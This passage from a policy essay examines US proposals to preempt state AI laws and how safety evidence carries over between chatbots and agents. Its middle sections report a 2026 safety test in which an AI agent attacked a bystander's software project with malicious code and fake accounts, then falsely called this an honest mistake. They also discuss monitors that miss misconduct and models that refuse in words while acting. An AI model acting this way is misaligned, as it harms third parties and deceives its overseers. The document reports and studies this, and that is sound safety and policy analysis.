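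Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, adopted the same distinction in their draft Great American AI Act, released on 4 June 2026. The draft would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that states could still regulate what happens after a company deploys a model, including how others build it into products and use it. Federal rules would replace the three frontier laws, and the draft would also block California's law on training data.

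Trahan's office also listed the part of another California law that requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, sound and video. This is an odd example of a rule about development, because it applies to a finished product's output and depends on how many people use the product. A company might train the model to add the watermark, but it could also use ordinary software to add it afterwards. If the sponsors counted this as development, a court could do the same with many other rules.

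More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress on 16 June to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained to Roll Call (2026) that the draft turned a floor under state rules into "a federal ceiling".

### The FRONTIER Act

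In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its federal duties would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. The duties would increase with the company's size. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for yearly audits. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

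The bill replaces the word "development" with a list of three subjects on which states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and rules for government purchases. The table compares the bill with the two earlier proposals. For the moratorium, it uses Haykel's and MultiState's assessments where they gave one.

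| State rule | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers may not use AI that discriminates (Illinois) | Likely blocked | Kept | Kept |
| Limits on addictive feeds for children (New York) | Possibly blocked | Kept | Kept |
| Protections for minors who use companion chatbots (California) | Probably blocked | Probably kept | Kept |
| Descriptions of training data (California) | Likely blocked | Blocked | Probably kept |
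| Watermarks on generated images (California) | Likely blocked | Partly blocked | Probably kept |
| Safety reports by frontier developers (three states) | Likely blocked | Replaced by federal rules | Probably replaced by federal rules |

The last entry includes "probably" because the clause contains the word "new". Trahan's office wrote that the clause is aimed at laws including SB 53, but California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because the law is already in force.

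The bill also covers too many kinds of system, as the moratorium did, though on a smaller scale. Its federal duties begin at 10^26 operations, but it defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, unless they only deploy it. Suppose a company trains a small classifier to find tumours on X-rays, and a state requires makers of medical AI to report dangerous failures. The third subject on the list includes reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", so the company could argue that the state may not demand them. The new federal reporting duty wouldn't apply to the company either, because its classifier is not a frontier model.

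The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this. The clause's heading refers to "Frontier AI", and a court might read the clause as limited to frontier AI. The other two subjects cause less trouble because they concern only catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk from frontier models. Congress could fix the problem by replacing "AI model" with "frontier model" throughout the list.

### Whether development and use can be kept apart

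The distinction makes sense for the language model in the running example. Its developer trains it once, and the four customers may sell their products in every state. The developer can't reasonably train a separate model for Ohio, but the recruitment firm can give extra notices to applicants in Illinois and change how it uses the rankings there. So training seems a better subject for national rules than hiring.

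But a state can often turn one kind of rule into the other by rewording it. For example, it could replace a rule that developers must test their models for bias before release with a ban on selling hiring software in the state unless its model has passed a bias test. The first rule regulates development and the second regulates sales, and Trahan's office counts "offering" a product among the activities that states could still regulate. Under either rule, the developer would have to run the same test to keep the recruitment firm as a customer. Similarly, a strict rule about what a chatbot may tell users could force a developer to retrain its model, even though the rule never mentions training.

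Some companies both develop and use AI. The companion app maker becomes a developer under the FRONTIER Act's definition if it gives its rented model a persona through further training, but not if it creates the same persona with written instructions. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to write its own code is both developing and using AI. SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on the risks of such internal use. Under a law that divides development from use, both Congress and California could claim authority to regulate it.

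A list of subjects handles most of these cases better than a single word does. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court would ask whether a state is demanding disclosures, audits or incident reports of the listed kinds. The bias rule would survive under either wording because bias is not a catastrophic risk. A list won't cover new kinds of rules, but Congress can add them, and states can act until it does.

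### Where Congress stands

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws as a class. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Cruz, majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a separate bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models and let the government block unsafe releases. Their draft would also override state AI laws. They had not published the text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether it would override only laws on frontier developers or a set of laws closer to the 2025 list.

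On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the House bill that calls for "floor preemption". According to Broadband Breakfast, state laws more protective than the federal one would stand, and weaker ones would be preempted. With a floor, defining the subjects too broadly would do less harm, because a strong state law would survive even if the definition covered it. But someone would have to decide which law is more protective. The FRONTIER Act as introduced is stronger than California's SB 53 on stolen model parameters, because it counts any theft as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 might still be stronger on other subjects, and the result could depend on whether a court compares whole statutes or single provisions.

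## Risk arguments that carry evidence from one kind of system to another

Legislators who write rules for frontier models, companion chatbots or hiring software rely on evidence about what those systems do, but much of it comes from tests of other kinds of system. For example, a company may ask a model whether an action is harmful, get a sensible answer, and conclude that an agent built on the model won't take that action. Researchers were able to check this inference after an agent attacked a stranger's software project during a safety test in July 2026.

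### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. Each agent had to obtain a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what they were capable of. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems.

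XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute ran seven models 122 times and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods first and failed. It then concluded, without adequate checks, that the simulated network used software from a public project, whose developer had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press for approval. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried again. Nobody approved the code, and the run ended when the model reached its token limit. The institute found no real-world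 harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the cyber safeguards used on its general-release models were switched off during the incident. Some of the institute's challenges were also faulty, because their instructions prohibited access to a network that the intended solution required. In 7 of 10 runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a paying customer's agent would attack somebody. But the missing safeguards don't explain why the model chose a bystander as its target.

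### Asking the model and letting it continue

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run for the institute. A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software condenses the earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 statements indicating that the developer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied realistic responses. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

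With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 statements, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays, though the researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing.

They then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it stopped in 22 of 25 replays. Mythos 5 apparently responded far more to a direct prohibition than to facts from which it could have inferred that it shouldn't attack. The three remaining attacks are worrying, but they don't show how often the model would ignore an ordinary instruction, which a customer would normally give at the start of a task rather than in a summary.

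Questioning the model would have revealed part of the problem. With few added statements, Mythos 5 often answered that the developer was simulated, and it gave bad reasons. The most common reason was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. Another was that the clock showed 2026, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, and all of them supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training to confirm that suspicion.

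Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all but the newer Claude Opus 5.5, often continued the attack even though they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

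To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the institute also built 100 simulated scenarios, each with a hacking challenge that the model had so far failed to solve. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, when it did not try, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
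|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the zero for Opus 5.5, because GPT-5.5 might have attacked if attacking had been easier. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs the model wrote, correctly, that its tool responses were fabricated.

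According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the newer Claude models' better results, while the institute cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. If recognition explains the results, the low figures might not hold outside a laboratory.

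### What question-and-answer tests can support

A question-and-answer test measures whether a model recognises harm and says so. That is useful evidence about a chatbot, which causes harm mainly through what it writes. The replays show that it can be almost worthless as evidence about an agent, because Mythos 5 could give the right answer and still attack. If the recruitment firm in the running example asked its model whether applicants' names should affect their ranking, the model would very likely answer no, but the firm would still have to test the rankings.

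A few short tests with tools may not be enough either. Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's in its own published tests, which included agents writing code and using computers. In the institute's scenarios, Mythos 5 attacked in 60 per cent of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent. The real difference may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs. Still, the general rating did little to predict behaviour on a long task with no permitted way forward.

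The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a similar problem with an earlier model. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Long runs on a network are hard to test in a day. The institute concludes that companies should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual release and live monitoring.

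A monitor that depends on reading a model's reasoning can miss misconduct if the reasoning makes it look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in one of its own incidents, a monitor would probably not have flagged the conduct for this reason. A monitor that checks actions, such as creating an account on an outside website, would not have to rely on the model's reasoning.

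### Refusing in words while using the tool

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat and tool use under more controlled conditions. In an experiment with 2,304 prompts, models with tools carried out unsafe requests that they had refused in text. In the worst cases, a model carried out as many as 66 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to how safely it used tools.

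The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models and found that, in four of five, the signal associated with refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe actions in four of the five models, which suggests that the weaker signal is not the whole explanation. When restoring it did work, it mostly stopped the model from using the tool at all rather than making it use the tool safely.

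A model can refuse and comply in the same reply. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that across seven models, 33.6 per cent of the harmful tool calls came with a genuine refusal in words. In these cases, the model had already sent a lookup request when it wrote that it would not help. A tester who read only the text would count the reply as a successful refusal. These calls only retrieved information, so the damage was limited, but an agent that had already sent an email could not undo that by refusing afterwards.

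*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the boundary between chatbot and agent depends partly on whether a model has access to tools, even if it doesn't use them. Models with tools still held a good deal of information about whether a request was harmful, but they refused at a different threshold and were easier to manipulate. Much of this change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone told the model to use it. A company that tests its chatbot and then adds web search may therefore need to repeat the tests, even for conversations in which the chatbot never searches.

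### Cures cited against rules for chatbots

Confusing different kinds of AI system also affects arguments about whether to regulate at all. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. Williams and Winters complain that supporters of a modest rule on tenant screening have to answer this kind of argument.

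The premise that AI would save lives is plausible for some systems. A driverless car that crashes less often than a human driver saves lives, and a model that predicts the shapes of proteins may help researchers develop a drug. But the conclusion concerns "AI", which includes systems that do neither. California's limit on how long a child can talk to a companion chatbot does not slow down work on protein models. Even the state's law on frontier models exempts a model that can only work with genetic sequences.

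Andreessen's argument is stronger when a rule applies to general-purpose models, because scientists use those too. A ban on training larger ones could delay medical research, and its supporters would have to show that the ban was worth the delay. A rule that reduces chatbot sales could also reduce research, if those sales pay for scientific work at the same company. The size of that effect depends on how much the rule costs the company, and a requirement to refer suicidal users to a crisis line probably costs very little.

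### Fears about agents applied to all AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not specify a kind of AI.

To cause a catastrophe by escaping human control, an AI system would need to pursue a goal over many steps, affect things outside itself and get around people's attempts to stop it. A capable agent might do all of these, but a credit scorer can do none of them, since it takes in a loan file, produces a number and stops. Schwab and colleagues list several risks that narrow systems do not carry, including resistance to correction or shutdown and serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. Help with weapons or cyberattacks doesn't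 require an agent, because a chatbot can give it to a person who intends to do the rest. The phrase "extinction from AI" therefore combines a fear about agents with a fear about what people might learn from a chatbot, and these call for different precautions.

The evidence for loss of control also comes from agents. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations with models from six developers, including itself, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It separated cases in which a model obeyed a harmful request from cases in which the model acted on its own aims. Only the second kind supports a fear of losing control. Because Anthropic was looking for such failures, the simulations can't show how common they are in ordinary use.

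The signatories can fairly reply that one sentence has no room for definitions and that nobody thought they meant spam filters. Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had avoided the ambiguity by asking developers to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter called for a specific measure, so it had to say what the measure covered. The one-sentence wording causes trouble when a legislator takes a fear about agents as a reason to regulate everything called AI, or when an opponent points to harmless software to make the fear look silly.

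### Flaws cited as reassurance

People who dismiss these fears sometimes make the reverse mistake. In October 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity was nonsense. He argued that language models lack abilities that even a house cat has, such as lasting memory, planning and an understanding of the physical world.

That was a reasonable description of many chatbots in 2024. It fits the agents of 2026 less well, because the software around the model supplies some of what was missing. The summary in the July test served as a memory, and a loop of tool calls let Mythos 5 keep trying new approaches when something failed. An argument based on what a chatbot can't do has to be checked again when somebody builds an agent on a newer model. The mistakes of a narrow classifier are even weaker evidence about agents. A court has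 good reason not to use software that predicts reoffending badly, but the software's errors don't show whether an agent will obey its limits.

The incident is also evidence that a system with obvious flaws can be dangerous. Mythos 5 attacked partly because it reasoned badly about whether the developer was real, and a more careful model might have stopped. Flaws are reassuring only if they prevent a system from acting effectively, and Mythos 5 could still write the code, create the accounts and argue with reviewers.

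This evidence supports the fear that an agent will disregard other people's interests when those interests conflict with its assigned goal. It doesn't show that LeCun was wrong about the larger threat, because the attack failed, people noticed it, and Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was most likely trying to complete its assigned task rather than pursuing some other aim.

### When evidence does carry over

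A chatbot and an agent can run on the same model and share its capabilities, so evidence about one is relevant to the other. If an agent can find a weakness in a program, a chatbot running on the same model can probably explain that weakness to a user, unless a filter prevents it. The July test is therefore relevant to the companion app in the running example if the app uses a model with similar capabilities.

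Evidence about how a model uses its capabilities carries over less reliably between systems. The companion app has no tools, so it can't create fake accounts, even if its model would do so with a browser. But the same tendency to reason towards a convenient conclusion might appear in conversation, for instance if the app is supposed to keep users talking and a user asks whether to see a doctor instead. The hacking test doesn't show that this would happen, but it would be worth checking.

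The effects of training can also carry over from plain text to tool calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, the researchers retrained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. In three combinations of model and training method, the models also made fewer harmful tool calls and still handled harmless requests properly. Another model, Llama-3.2-3B, made fewer harmful calls but used its tool for only 80.7 per cent of the harmless requests. The researchers describe the experiment as a pilot.

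Whether evidence carries over also depends on the safeguards around the model. Anthropic applied its agent-safety results for Mythos 5 "by extension" to Fable 5, its general-release model. That is reasonable for what the two have in common, but Fable 5 has cyber safeguards that were absent in the July test, so the 60 per cent figure can't be applied to it directly. In general, tools seem to weaken refusals, so a bad result in chat is a good reason to worry about an agent built on the same model, while a good result is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe.

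### Counting incidents

Campaigners and researchers often cite rising incident totals as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. Schwab and colleagues repeat widely used figures from Stanford University's AI Index. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55 per cent. They say such monitors indicate a rising pattern but do not give a complete picture.

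The database covers nearly everything called AI. Its older entries include a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the COMPAS reoffending score, and unsuitable videos on YouTube Kids. The two totals don't show whether the additional 129 incidents involved cars, deepfakes, chatbots or agents. They also don't show whether the systems became more dangerous, more people used them, or journalists reported more of their failures. A legislator who wants to regulate companion chatbots would need to know how many incidents involved them and, preferably, how many people used them.

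Incident totals also depend on what counts as one incident. A database could record the UK institute's test as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions, and XenoSpectrum warns that the 19 actions were not independent. Changing the counting rule could change a yearly total even if the events were the same.

In the same test, models went outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3 per cent), and the other five models in none of their 44. All seven were working as agents on the same kind of task, so even a total limited to "agents" would have hidden the main finding, that one model accounted for most of the breaches.

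### The effect of the word itself

The name given to a system can change what people conclude from the same facts. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Langer and colleagues (2022) described automated decision systems to members of the public under different names. In two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, the name affected people's perceptions of the systems, such as how complex they seemed, and their evaluations, such as how much they trusted them.

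A survey that finds the public distrusts "AI" in hiring may therefore not predict how people would react to "a computer program" that does the same job. A company could also choose whichever name makes its product sound better. A bank could call its credit scorer "AI" in an advertisement and "a statistical formula" in a rejection letter, and both would be defensible descriptions of the same regression. However, the experiments predate ChatGPT, and people who read "AI" now may think of a chatbot, so the size of the effect has probably changed.

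The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids some of these problems by limiting its subject to general-purpose AI and concentrating on risks at the frontier of capability. It does not assess ordinary credit scorers, so it provides no evidence that they are safe. The report still covers systems as different as companion apps and agents. Its evidence on loneliness among users of companion apps can support a rule on those apps, but not a restriction on a coding agent that runs on the same model.
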